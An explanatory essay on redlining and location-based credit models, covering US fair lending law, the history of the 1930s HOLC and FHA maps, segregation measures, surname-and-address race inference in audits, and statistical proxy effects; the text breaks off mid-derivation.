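# Redlining and credit models that use location: what US fair-housing and lending law says about geographic proxies for race

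## Redlining, credit models and the question they raise

Redlining is the practice of refusing credit, or offering it on worse terms, because of the racial makeup of the area where the applicant lives or the property is located. The name comes from the red shading on neighborhood-rating maps of the 1930s. US federal law has prohibited the practice for more than fifty years. Lenders long ago replaced maps with statistical models, and a model can include facts about an applicant's neighborhood without including anyone's race. Lenders, regulators, civil-rights groups and scholars disagree about whether a lender that uses such a model is discriminating.

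Suppose Ellis and Morgan apply to the same lender for the same loan. Each earns $60,000 a year and owes $8,000, and neither has missed a payment in ten years. The lender uses a credit model, a formula fitted to records of earlier loans, to estimate the probability that each applicant will default (fail to repay). It refuses anyone whose estimate is above 6 percent and charges the rest more interest as the estimate rises. One input to the model is the share of past loans that went into default in the applicant's census tract, a small statistical area of roughly 4,000 people. That share is 3 percent in Ellis's tract, where most residents are white, and 9 percent in Morgan's, where most are Black. All their other data match, but because of this difference the model's estimate is 4 percent for Ellis and 7 percent for Morgan, so the lender approves Ellis and refuses Morgan.

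If accused of discrimination, the lender can reply that race is not among the model's inputs and that the same formula applied to both people. It would also have refused a white applicant with Morgan's finances and address. The tract figure may also help the lender judge risk, because neighbors get into financial trouble at the same time when a local employer closes or house prices fall.

Where Black and white households live apart, any number computed from an address sorts applicants partly by race, even if nobody intended it to. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US financial firms check their models. Participants described reviews that look beyond race itself to inputs that correlate strongly with it. One interviewee from the regulators' side had seen firms sort variables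 into a red list of banned variables, a yellow list of those that need study, and a green list of those clearly related to creditworthiness. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, so the interviews cannot show how common each practice is, but they do show that people who do this work don't consider it enough to leave race out of a model.

### Redlining and reverse redlining

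The definition of redlining raises another problem for the lender's reply. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervises many banks. Its manual for examiners, *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024), defines redlining as providing unequal access to credit, or unequal terms, because of the race or another protected characteristic "of the residents of the area". Because this definition concerns the neighbors' race, a white Morgan in a mostly Black tract could be a victim of redlining, and not knowing Morgan's race would be no defense for the lender.

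Regulators once defined redlining more narrowly. A 1994 joint policy statement, quoted by the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organization (NFHA (2022)), covered only residential loans and considered only the neighborhood where the property stood. The later definition, which five federal agencies share and which appears in the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, also covers the area where the credit seeker lives. This addition matters for credit models because a car loan or credit card has no property location, only a borrower's address.

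Bankers do not dispute the basic idea. *Identifying and Addressing Redlining Risk*, a paper from the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), uses nearly the same definition and gives the example of a bank that avoids making home loans in neighborhoods where most residents are Black or Hispanic. The disagreement is over cases where a formula produces that pattern without anyone at the bank deciding to avoid those neighborhoods.

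In reverse redlining, a lender does business in a neighborhood but offers worse products there. The FDIC's guidance for banks describes it as targeting borrowers or areas with less advantageous products or services on a prohibited ground. A company that sold high-fee mortgages door to door in Black neighborhoods, to people who could have qualified for ordinary ones, would fit this description.

Reverse redlining can also raise a tract's default rate, because expensive loans are harder to repay. If lenders steered such loans into Morgan's tract ten years ago, part of its 9 percent default rate reflects the loans' terms rather than the borrowers' reliability, and a model that uses only the default rate cannot separate the two. Morgan, who has never missed a payment, would then be judged partly by the terms of loans that lenders sold to the neighbors. A high default rate alone does not establish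 that this happened in a given tract.

### Places, protected characteristics and models

A ZIP code is an area that the US Postal Service uses to deliver mail. A census tract is an area that the Census Bureau draws for statistics, and most lending data is published by tract. A model can use either one directly, as a label for the place, or indirectly, through a number such as the area's average income, default rate or recent change in house prices. All of these are location features. A location feature that carries information about race, and can stand in for it in a decision, is a geographic proxy.

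A protected characteristic, which regulations call a "prohibited basis", is a trait that a lender may not legally use to decide how to treat people. The two main lending statutes list different traits. Both include race, color, religion, national origin and sex. One adds marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law. The other adds disability and family status, which mainly protects households with children. Neither lists a person's address, so a lender may use location itself, and legal problems arise only when location is connected to a listed trait.

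A model acquires that connection from data on past loans. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, explains that developers give a machine-learning program a large set of labeled examples, and the program finds which attributes go along with each label. For a credit model, the examples are old loans labeled "repaid" or "defaulted". If the old loans from Morgan's tract defaulted more often and the tract is available as an input, the program will usually find the pattern and use it, without anyone writing a rule about the tract.

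The same study describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort its applicants. The developers used the school's earlier admission files as examples. Staff had apparently favored men and people without an immigrant background in those years, and the program did the same. Credit models differ in one respect that helps the lender's case, because their labels record a fact, whether people repaid, rather than an official's opinion of the applicant. But repayment records exist only for loans that were made, and they reflect the terms the lender set.

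### Four statutes

Black and colleagues count four federal laws as the foundation of fair lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in the sale and rental of housing and in home lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, or ECOA, forbids discrimination in any aspect of any credit transaction, including mortgages, store cards and small-business loans. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to collect, report and publish data on individual mortgages, so that outsiders can look for suspicious patterns. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires banks to serve the communities where they operate, including low- and moderate-income neighborhoods. Only the Fair Housing Act and ECOA prohibit discrimination, so Morgan could not win a discrimination claim under the disclosure law, though data published under it might help prove one.

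### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

"Discrimination" has two meanings in this field. The first, disparate treatment, is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, including by using a proxy for it. The FDIC manual gives the example of two couples who apply for car loans. The lender finds a court judgment in the non-minority couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that the court has since vacated it, and approves the loan. The lender rejects the minority couple, whose report also has a bad entry, without discussing it with them. Under the manual, an examiner need not show prejudice or any conscious wish to discriminate beyond the difference in treatment itself, although lawyers often describe disparate treatment as intentional discrimination.

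Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule causes unjustified harm to a protected group, regardless of intent. The manual's example is a bank that makes no loan under $60,000 on a single-family house. The minimum applies to everyone but disproportionately excludes minority applicants, because of their incomes or because houses are cheaper where they live. Location can therefore contribute to the disparity even though the rule mentions only a dollar amount. The disparity alone does not prove a violation. The bank may show a real business need for the minimum, but it may still lose if another policy would meet that need with less harm.

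The case of Ellis and Morgan falls between these two. Regulators class redlining as disparate treatment because the lender acts on the basis of who lives in an area. A tract default rate inside a formula looks more like the $60,000 minimum, a neutral number with an uneven result. Which description fits depends on facts missing from the example, such as why the developers wanted the tract default rate and how much it improves a prediction that already includes the borrower's own record.

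### The dispute over ECOA

For decades the choice between the two descriptions mattered less, because federal regulators read both the Fair Housing Act and ECOA as covering both kinds of discrimination. That changed in April 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the rules that implement ECOA. Since 1977, Regulation B had included language endorsing an "effects test", the regulatory name for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaces that language with a statement that ECOA does not provide for such a test. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, the change took effect on July 21, and the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

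The CFPB bases its case on how the laws are worded. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court relied on the law's phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which refers to an act's result rather than its motive. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other listed traits, and the CFPB finds no reference to results in it. The agency also worries that lenders who fear liability for disparities will start considering race when they write their policies, which ECOA was meant to prevent.

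Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents cited a Senate report from 1976, the year Congress extended ECOA from sex and marital status to race, which left courts and agencies "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". They also made a stronger argument from statutory text. In the same 2015 decision, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's lending section, which has no wording about results either. The CFPB concedes this but answers that the Court barely explained the step, and that such a reading needs closely related language nearby, which ECOA lacks.

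The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it does, but commenters on the rule identified only one federal appeals court that had squarely held so and two that had assumed it without deciding. Courts, not the CFPB, have the final say on what the statute means, as the agency acknowledges, and the question is now before them. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second such case.

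The new rule still prohibits disparate treatment in every kind of credit. A lender violates ECOA if it uses neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting people because of that characteristic. A lender that put tract default rates into its model to keep Black borrowers out would still be liable.

If the lender had no such purpose, Morgan's options now depend largely on what the loan was for. If it was to buy a house, Morgan can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the rule will probably matter most for credit the Act doesn't cover, such as credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business loans. If the loan was for a car, a federal claim based on the model's effects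 could succeed only if Morgan first persuaded a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA.

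## How neighborhood ratings decided who got a mortgage

In the 1930s two federal agencies began to rate American neighborhoods for mortgage risk. Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in 1933 to help homeowners who had fallen behind on their payments during the Depression. HOLC bought their mortgages from lenders and gave them new loans on easier terms. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA, not to be confused with the Fair Housing Act) followed in 1934. It insured private lenders against losses from borrowers who defaulted, but did not make loans itself.

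Redlining began before HOLC and the FHA existed. *Redlining and the Homeowners' Loan Corporation* (Hillier, 2003) describes a New York lenders' group that was sharing block-by-block maps by 1932 and urging its member banks to avoid areas with many Black residents. But the agencies made loans longer, which created a new reason to rate neighborhoods. Mortgages in the 1920s were usually short, so lenders had little reason to worry about an area's distant future. HOLC's loans ran for fifteen years and the FHA's for twenty or more, so officials wanted to predict what a street would be like in the 1950s.

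### The HOLC maps

Between 1935 and 1940 the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) mapped 239 cities. Its field agents consulted local brokers, appraisers and lenders, and filled in a form for each neighborhood. They recorded the age, price, building material and condition of the houses, and whether mortgage money was available. They also recorded the residents' race, ethnicity and immigrant background. HOLC then gave each neighborhood a grade from A to D and a color on the map.

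*The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) reproduces the definitions of the four neighborhood grades from a 1937 federal appraisal manual. An A area (green) was "homogeneous" and in demand in good times and bad. A B area (blue) was like a 1935 car, still good but no longer what people with money were buying. A C area (yellow) was becoming obsolete and showed "infiltration of a lower grade population". In a D area (red), the changes under way in C areas had already happened.

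Agents cited race explicitly on the forms. In Tacoma, Washington, one agent wrote that a red area might have qualified as "low yellow" except for "the number of Negroes and low class Foreign families" living there. The finished map showed only a color representing risk.

HOLC put almost every Black neighborhood in the D category, but most people in D areas were not Black. In 1930, just before the mapping, Black residents made up 14.6 percent of the population in D areas and 1.5 percent in C areas. *HOLC Maps*, by Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, tried to separate the agents' racial bias from neighborhood conditions and concluded that bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest zones. Earlier discrimination had already pushed most of those households into poor areas with old housing, so agents who graded only buildings and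 incomes would have produced a similar map.

### The FHA's scoring system

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) scored each application partly on the neighborhood. Under its *Underwriting Manual* (1938), a lender sent in the borrower's finances, a description of the house and photographs of the street. A preliminary examiner looked up the address on maps showing the agency's existing location ratings and "ineligible areas". If the location clearly failed, the examiner could recommend rejection at once. Borderline cases went on to a full review.

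In that review, staff rated the property, the location and the borrower separately, much as in a modern scorecard. They scored the borrower on five features worth a total of 100 points, including 20 for job stability and 25 for "motivation". If they marked any feature "Reject", the whole category was rated "Reject" regardless of the points, so an applicant could be turned down over one feature despite doing well on everything else.

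The race of people living nearby affected a location's rating because valuers used it to predict whether the area would remain stable. The FHA's *Underwriting Manual* (1936) taught valuers to favor places where a park or other barrier kept out business, "lower class occupancy, and inharmonious racial groups". Another paragraph of that edition, quoted in America's Black Holocaust Museum's *The 1936 manual that enshrined racism in America's housing*, instructed them to check whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived nearby and to predict whether those groups would move in.

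Racially restrictive covenants, deed clauses that barred people of certain races from living in a house, improved a location's FHA rating. Trinity College's *FHA Underwriting Manual*, a set of notes on the 1936 text, cites a paragraph that lists such a ban among the effective deed restrictions. The 1938 edition covered them under "Protection from Adverse Influences". Its instructions for new subdivisions generally reserved high ratings for places with adequate protection. Developers could provide that protection by writing covenants into the deeds.

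The neighbors' race could also lower the borrower's score. Under paragraph 1032 of the 1938 manual, examiners were to deduct points for motivation from anyone buying a home among "a class or race of people" that might weaken the buyer's interest in the property. The theory was that such a buyer would try less hard to keep up the payments. The deduction could be large enough to cause a rejection, though a borrower who already lived in similar surroundings might lose fewer points.

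Congress had told the FHA to insure only "economically sound" loans, and officials defended their rules on that ground. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) accepts the officials' claim that, in the racial climate of the time, house prices fell when a neighborhood changed from white to Black, but adds that the FHA's refusals to insure loans probably made the fall worse. The lender in the case of Ellis and Morgan could similarly argue that its tract figure predicts losses, and this could be true even if lenders had helped to cause those losses.

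FHA ratings influenced loans that the agency never insured. Insured loans were safer for lenders and easier to resell, so lenders studied what the agency would accept. A Baltimore lender wrote in 1937 that FHA approval of a single house on a block provided "a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties". An officer at a New Jersey building and loan association expected to make no loans in areas without the agency's approval.

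### Did the maps do the damage?

HOLC made about 90 percent of its loans before the mapping started, so it could not have relied on the maps for most of its lending. If the maps restricted credit, it was because other institutions used them. According to Hillier, HOLC's parent agency allowed only 50 to 60 copies of each map and gave none to private firms. Aaronson and colleagues are less sure that officials followed this policy. Thousands of real estate professionals had helped with the surveys, and the parent agency also taught lenders to make their own security maps.

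Hillier tested the maps' influence in Philadelphia with mortgage records from 1938 to 1950. She took a random sample of 500 properties across the city, plus every property in four small areas where several HOLC grades met. Red areas did not have consistently fewer mortgages, and no type of lender refused them altogether. But across the city, interest rates were about 0.4 percentage points higher for each step down in grade, at a time when rates ranged only from 4 to 6 percent. Hillier could control for the house and for earlier foreclosures on the block, but had no records of borrowers' creditworthiness or of rejected applications. Her results rule out a total boycott of red areas in Philadelphia, but cannot show how many people asked for a loan and failed to get one.

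Aaronson and colleagues studied what happened to neighborhoods over the following decades. They combined maps of 149 cities with census data from 1910 to 2010 and compared quarter-mile-deep strips on either side of HOLC boundaries. Neighbors that close share the same job market and bus lines, but the two sides were already becoming more different before HOLC arrived. Along boundaries between C and D areas, the Black share of the population was 2.6 percentage points higher on the D side in 1910 and 6.2 points higher in 1930.

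To account for that drift, the researchers compared real HOLC boundaries with ones that HOLC might have drawn but didn't. They laid a half-mile grid over each city and kept the grid lines that did not coincide with a HOLC boundary. They gave the most weight to lines whose two sides had differed before 1930 in the same ways as the two sides of a real boundary. They then estimated the effect of a lower grade by taking the change in the gap across real boundaries and subtracting the change across these comparison lines.

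Between 1930 and 1970, the gap in the Black share of the population across real C–D boundaries grew from 6.2 to 11.3 percentage points, an increase of 5.1. Across the comparison lines, where HOLC had drawn no boundary, the gap fell from 5.3 points to slightly below zero, a decrease of 6.0. The difference between these two changes gives an estimated effect of 11.1 points. More than half of that comes from the decrease across the comparison lines, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the gaps across the real boundaries would also have closed if HOLC had not drawn them.

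A second test doesn't rely on the comparison lines. It uses boundaries that seem accidental, as if an agent had picked a convenient street to close off a shape, with nearly similar people on either side in 1930. Across these boundaries, the gap in the Black share rose from 0.7 percentage points in 1930 to 9.1 in 1970, then fell to 1.6 by 2010. These results are close to the main estimate, so it is hard to attribute the finding on segregation to the method.

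Lower grades also hurt homeownership and house values. Through 1980, homeownership on the D side of real boundaries stayed 3 to 4 percentage points below the C side, while the gap at the comparison lines soon closed. House values on the D side were about 16 percent lower in 1930 and 27 percent lower in 1980, but less than 3 percent lower by 2010. The effect on homeownership lasted longer between B and C areas, where the gap was still about 7 percentage points in 2010, or half that at the boundaries that looked accidental. Hardly any Black families lived in B or C areas when HOLC graded them, so a C grade could hurt a white neighborhood too.

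Fishback, Rose and colleagues doubt that the HOLC maps caused these patterns. The FHA had destroyed its records of where it insured loans, so they collected more than 16,000 mortgages from county land records for Baltimore; Peoria, Illinois; and Greensboro, North Carolina. They placed each loan on the HOLC map of its city and looked up as many borrowers as they could in the census. The table gives the percentage of each group in areas that HOLC graded D.

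| City | Homeowners, 1940 | HOLC loans, 1933–36 | FHA-insured loans, 1935–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 23.4 | 23.2 | 1.6 |
| Peoria | 29.8 | 19.4 | 2.2 |
| Greensboro | 18.6 | 17.1 | 1.2 |

HOLC also lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers, or at a higher rate. In Greensboro they were 22.9 percent of homeowners and 21.5 percent of HOLC's borrowers. In Baltimore they were 4 percent of homeowners and about 10 percent of its borrowers. By contrast, Fishback, Rose and colleagues found only 25 Black borrowers in Baltimore, one in Greensboro and none in Peoria among the FHA borrowers they could match to the census. HOLC's lending figures do not rule out discrimination, however. In *Who Received Loans?*, a separate article on Philadelphia, Hillier found evidence that the agency supported segregation when it resold foreclosed homes.

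Eleven Black homeowners with FHA loans lived in a single Baltimore neighborhood, Morgan Park, which a Black college had developed for Black residents. Its covenants excluded white people, a stream separated it from most of its neighbors, and its streets did not connect to the white district next door. The FHA seems to have accepted prosperous Black borrowers when the area was new and fully segregated. This fits a rule about racial stability better than a flat ban on Black borrowers.

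The strongest evidence against the FHA is the timing. It began insuring loans in these cities in spring 1935, before HOLC finished its maps of them in 1937 and 1938. Few of the early FHA-insured loans went to places that HOLC later colored red, and the pattern barely changed after the maps were finished. In Baltimore, HOLC replaced a 1936 map with a harsher one in 1937, but FHA insurance held steady even in areas whose grade had changed.

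The loan records cover only three cities, include only approved loans, and stop in 1940. Part of the gap between the agencies also reflects their different jobs. Congress wanted the FHA to revive construction, and builders put up new houses mostly on open land at the edge of town. HOLC refinanced existing mortgages, wherever the homes were.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that where HOLC and FHA boundaries coincided, their estimates combine the effects of both agencies. In Chicago, the one city where they could compare the two agencies' maps, about 82 percent of the population lived in places with the same grade on both. Neighborhoods on the lower-graded side of a HOLC boundary could have lost credit mainly because the FHA had drawn a boundary in the same place.

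HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities just above that size with 26 unmapped ones just below it. In 1930, average homeownership was 48 percent in the mapped cities and 46 percent in the unmapped ones. By 1980, it was 55 percent in the mapped cities and 58 percent in the unmapped ones. The FHA was a national program, so it alone doesn't easily explain why the mapped cities fell behind. The comparison covers only 53 cities, all of them small, so it can't settle the question for Baltimore or Chicago. On present evidence, the FHA was the main federal agent of exclusion, and the HOLC maps probably added to the harm, though researchers disagree about how much.

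### Redlining without racial language

By the end of the 1940s the FHA had stopped rating neighborhoods by race, and the Supreme Court had made racial covenants unenforceable. Other features of the system remained, including some that had never mentioned race. From 1938 the FHA could offer its longest terms and lowest down payments only on newly built houses. The rule had a respectable purpose, since new houses last longer and construction creates jobs. But builders had put up almost no new housing for Black buyers, so in practice the rule favored white borrowers.

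*Pockets of Poverty* (Appel and Nickerson, 2016) cites a government count of 2.7 million FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1950. About 50,000 of them, under 2 percent, went to Black borrowers, and half of those came through a program for military housing. The agency still rated race openly in those years, so the count can't show how much the neutral rules contributed, but it does show the disparity they started from. In the 1950s, the FHA and the Veterans Administration together insured about half of all outstanding mortgages on small residential properties.

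Private lenders could reach a similar result by limiting the age of houses or setting a minimum loan size. A bank that refuses houses more than forty years old excludes most of an old city district. A minimum loan, such as the $60,000 minimum in the FDIC manual's example, excludes places where houses are cheap. Both rules can save a lender money, because old houses may need repairs and a small loan costs nearly as much to process as a large one. They also exclude more homes as a neighborhood loses access to credit, because prices fall and few new houses are built.

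Hillier reports that in the late 1960s, savings and loan associations in Chicago drew red lines around neighborhoods where they expected racial change and made no mortgages there. Community groups in the city's Austin district coined the word "redlining" for this practice, although people now usually trace the word to the HOLC maps. The refusals applied to every borrower in a neighborhood, white or Black, but lenders chose the neighborhoods for racial reasons. Congress responded in the 1970s with the disclosure and reinvestment laws.

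### The precedent for a learned model

The FHA's lending in Baltimore is a closer match for a modern credit model than the agency's original rules, which put the racial test in writing. A lender that wrote down such a test today would lose a disparate-treatment case on its own documents. The FHA preferred to judge neighborhoods from block-by-block surveys, which in Peoria gave it figures for all 1,167 blocks. Baltimore had no such survey until 1940, yet the FHA's loans avoided the same kinds of neighborhoods there. Its chief housing economist, Homer Hoyt, had recommended using rents where surveys were missing, and Fishback, Rose and colleagues suspect that underwriters used rents or something like them.

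An underwriter who did this would have had a number that did not mention race but still steered loans away from Black neighborhoods. A machine-learning program can find such a number without anyone suggesting it. *HOLC Maps* similarly estimates that housing conditions and poverty alone would have put most Black households in the lowest grade, so leaving race off the form would have changed few of their grades.

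This history also affects the records a model learns from. When lenders withdraw from a neighborhood, fewer people can buy there and prices drop. Owners whose homes are worth less than the cost of replacing them spend less on repairs, and the buildings decay. Some Black families who could not get a mortgage bought "on contract" instead. They paid the seller in installments, usually at a higher effective interest rate, and owned nothing until the last payment. A family that missed one payment could lose everything it had paid.

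Today's house prices only partly reflect the 1930s maps. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps explain about 40 percent of the difference in house values between C and D areas from 1950 to 1980, but no more than 20 percent after that. However, a family that was shut out of ownership in 1950, or lost its house to a contract seller, gained no wealth when prices in the area recovered decades later. Its children had less help with a down payment and less to fall back on when they lost a job.

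Both earlier refusals to lend and the costly loans of reverse redlining may therefore account for some of the 9 percent default rate in Morgan's tract. If the lender turns Morgan down because of that rate, the tract loses another buyer, which puts the same downward pressure on house prices there as redlining did.

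## How much a location reveals about race

Lenders can learn something about applicants' race from their addresses because Black and white Americans still tend to live in different neighborhoods. Logan and Stults (2021), in *Metropolitan Segregation*, found that the typical white resident of a US metropolitan area in 2020 lived in a neighborhood that was 69 percent white and 9 percent Black. The typical Black resident's neighborhood was 41 percent Black and 34 percent white. In metropolitan Detroit, the average Black resident lived in a tract that was about three-quarters Black.

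Segregation has fallen slowly. The usual measure is the index of dissimilarity, the percentage of one group that would have to move to another tract for every tract to have the same mix. Between Black and white residents, it averaged 77 in 1980 and 55 in 2020. In 2020 it was about 46 between Hispanic and white residents and about 40 between Asian and white residents.

America's Health Rankings' *Residential segregation* reports that the Black-white segregation index ranged from 46 in Delaware to 80 in Montana in survey data for 2020 to 2024. A high index doesn't always mean that an address reveals much about race. Fewer than one in a hundred Montanans is Black, so a tract there can have several times the state's average share of Black residents and still be almost entirely white.

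Another index comes closer to what a lender would want to know. In *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, Carlson, Logan and Won used an index based on entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty. Suppose someone has to guess whether a resident of a metropolitan area is Black or white. The index is the share of the uncertainty removed by learning which small neighborhood the resident lives in. It averaged 0.74 in 1960 and 0.39 in 2020.

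About half of the 2020 figure comes from differences between central cities and suburbs or among suburbs. A lender that replaced census tract with town name in its model would therefore keep roughly half of the racial information.

An address alone is rarely enough to determine a person's race. In the typical Black resident's neighborhood, 59 percent of residents are not Black. Using the person's surname as well makes a prediction considerably more accurate.

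### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but most other lenders generally may not ask for it. That leaves regulators with nothing to compare when they want to know whether a car lender charges Black borrowers more. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, published in 2014, describes the agency's way around the problem, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines two sets of census figures in one formula:

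P(race | surname, tract) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(tract | race)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to a racial group. The second is the share of the group's members in the whole area who live in the tract.

Suppose that 30 percent of people with Morgan's surname are Black and 70 percent are white, leaving other groups aside. Morgan's tract holds 0.10 percent of the area's Black residents and 0.01 percent of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and tract figures for each group gives 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 for Black and 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007 for white. The first number is 81 percent of their sum, so BISG gives Morgan an 81 percent chance of being Black.

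The same calculation works with odds. A Black resident of the area is ten times as likely as a white one to live in this tract, so knowing the address multiplies the odds that the person is Black by ten, from 30:70 to 300:70. For someone with the same surname in a tract where the two percentages were reversed, the estimate would be 4 percent.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. That assumption fails when relatives settle near each other. The Census Bureau also publishes racial shares only for surnames shared by at least 100 people (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026, *ℓBISG*), so the estimate for someone with a rarer surname depends on the address alone.

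*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) traces BISG's prominence in enforcement to 2013, when the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally, a car lender, to pay borrowers $80 million over discriminatory loan pricing. Similar cases followed until 2016. Critics doubted that guesses about race could justify penalties of that size, and the Republican staff of a House committee called the method "junk science".

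Regulators and lenders who use BISG to test for bias rely on location carrying information about race. A lender that runs BISG on its own customers can hardly claim that the same tract codes carry no information about race in its credit model, but it can still argue that the model uses them for something other than inferring race.

### How wrong guesses distort an audit

Xin and colleagues tested the method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race when they registered. They used a version that adds first names, and assigned each voter to the likeliest group. Of the people they labeled Black, 73.9 percent had reported being Black. For people labeled white, the equivalent figure was 86.1 percent. The method mislabeled almost a third of the Black voters as white.

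To test how such errors affect a measured gap, the researchers assigned each voter the average monthly car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. When they grouped voters by reported race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 more than white voters'. They then replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race and grouped voters by inferred race instead. The gap shrank to $1.71 because the group inferred to be Black included many white voters, who had lower premiums.

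With the original premiums and the inferred labels, however, the gap grew to $3.42. The method tends to assign people to whichever group dominates their ZIP code. A white resident of a mostly Black ZIP code is more likely than other white people to be labeled Black, and also faces that ZIP code's higher premium. The inferred label therefore partly measures where people live. After adjustment for age and sex, the gap was still larger by inferred race ($3.26) than by reported race ($2.55).

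These were average advertised prices in 100 ZIP codes, not prices the voters had paid, and insurance is not credit. But Ellis and Morgan's lender also bases decisions partly on place. A BISG audit of its model would probably count some of Morgan's white neighbors as Black and some of Ellis's Black neighbors as white, and so exaggerate the racial gap in approvals. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, describe an earlier simulation that fits this reasoning. A regression on BISG probabilities measured the gap correctly when the simulated lender charged a fee directly by race, but not when it set the fee by neighborhood income.

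Other audits understate the racial gap. Chasalow and colleagues prove that assigning each person their most likely race shrinks the measured gap within an area, as long as people's names have no connection to the outcome apart from race. The gap shrinks by a percentage equal to the sum of the two labeling error rates. If 10 percent of the people labeled Black are white, and 20 percent of those labeled white are Black, the gap shrinks by 30 percent, so a true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 7.

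Using the probabilities instead of assigning labels doesn't always solve this problem. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small-business loan applications in which the approval gap was 1.4 percentage points when weighted by BISG probabilities, but 2.3 points when race was estimated from images of the applicants.

Marriage causes further errors, mostly for Asian and Hispanic women. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that a method using names and addresses correctly identified 65 percent of Asian men but 55 percent of Asian women in the voter files of six southern states. Women who had taken the surname of a husband of another race accounted for about half of the difference. The method was slightly more accurate for Black women than for Black men.

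For audits of location-based models, Fisher and colleagues suggest estimating race from surnames alone. This makes each estimate less certain but removes its direct link to the tract. They also tested better estimators of the adverse impact ratio, which is a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, on 2023 Los Angeles mortgage data that recorded race. A common weighting method had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points in the Black-white ratio, and a regression using race probabilities adjusted for income reduced it to 2.2. Part of the test was simulated, so the improvement on a real lender's files could be smaller.

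### Location without a ZIP code

A model can include location in less obvious forms than ZIP codes, tract averages and local house prices. Distance to the nearest bank branch depends on the applicant's address, and card transactions reveal location because people buy groceries and gas near home.

Deleting the ZIP code may achieve little, because several inputs that look harmless can together carry the same information. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding.

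The arithmetic is the same as in BISG. Suppose that 12 percent of a lender's applicants are Black and the rest are white, and that one range of local house prices is four times as common among Black applicants as among white ones. Among applicants in that range, 35 percent are Black. Suppose a range of branch distances and a pattern of card use are also each four times as common among Black applicants. If the three inputs are independent within each racial group, together they multiply the odds that an applicant is Black by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and 90 percent of the applicants who match all three are Black.

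Real location features overlap, so they will usually reveal less than this calculation suggests. House prices and branch distance, for example, may both reflect neighborhood income, in which case knowing both reveals little more than knowing one. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) noted in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* that the idea of redundant encodings was common in theory but had little empirical evidence behind it. A lender has to measure how much a particular set of inputs reveals about race.

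Many lenders' reviews could miss the problem. The reviews that Black and colleagues describe check each of a model's features separately for signs that it is a proxy, and each of the three inputs above might pass. Firms usually also test their highest-risk models for disparities in outcomes between groups, which could catch the combined effect.

### Separating a proxy from a cause

A location feature can carry information about race and also predict default for other reasons, such as the closure of a local employer. Omitted-variable bias, a standard result in statistics, separates the feature's weight into a part due to its link with race and a part due to those other reasons.

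Suppose the true relationship between default and two facts about an applicant is

default = a + b × location + c × race + error.

Here location is the tract's default rate, and race is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. b is the effect of location among applicants of the same race. c is the remaining difference between Black and white applicants in tracts with the same default rate. It covers everything missing from the model that differs between the groups on average, such as savings, relatives who can help, or the terms of earlier loans, so it doesn't mean that race causes default.

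Race also varies with location:

race = g + d × location + error,

where d is how much the Black share of applicants rises for each extra percentage point in the tract's default rate. If the lender leaves race out, the second equation in effect takes its place in the first:

default = (a + cg) + (b + cd) × location + error.

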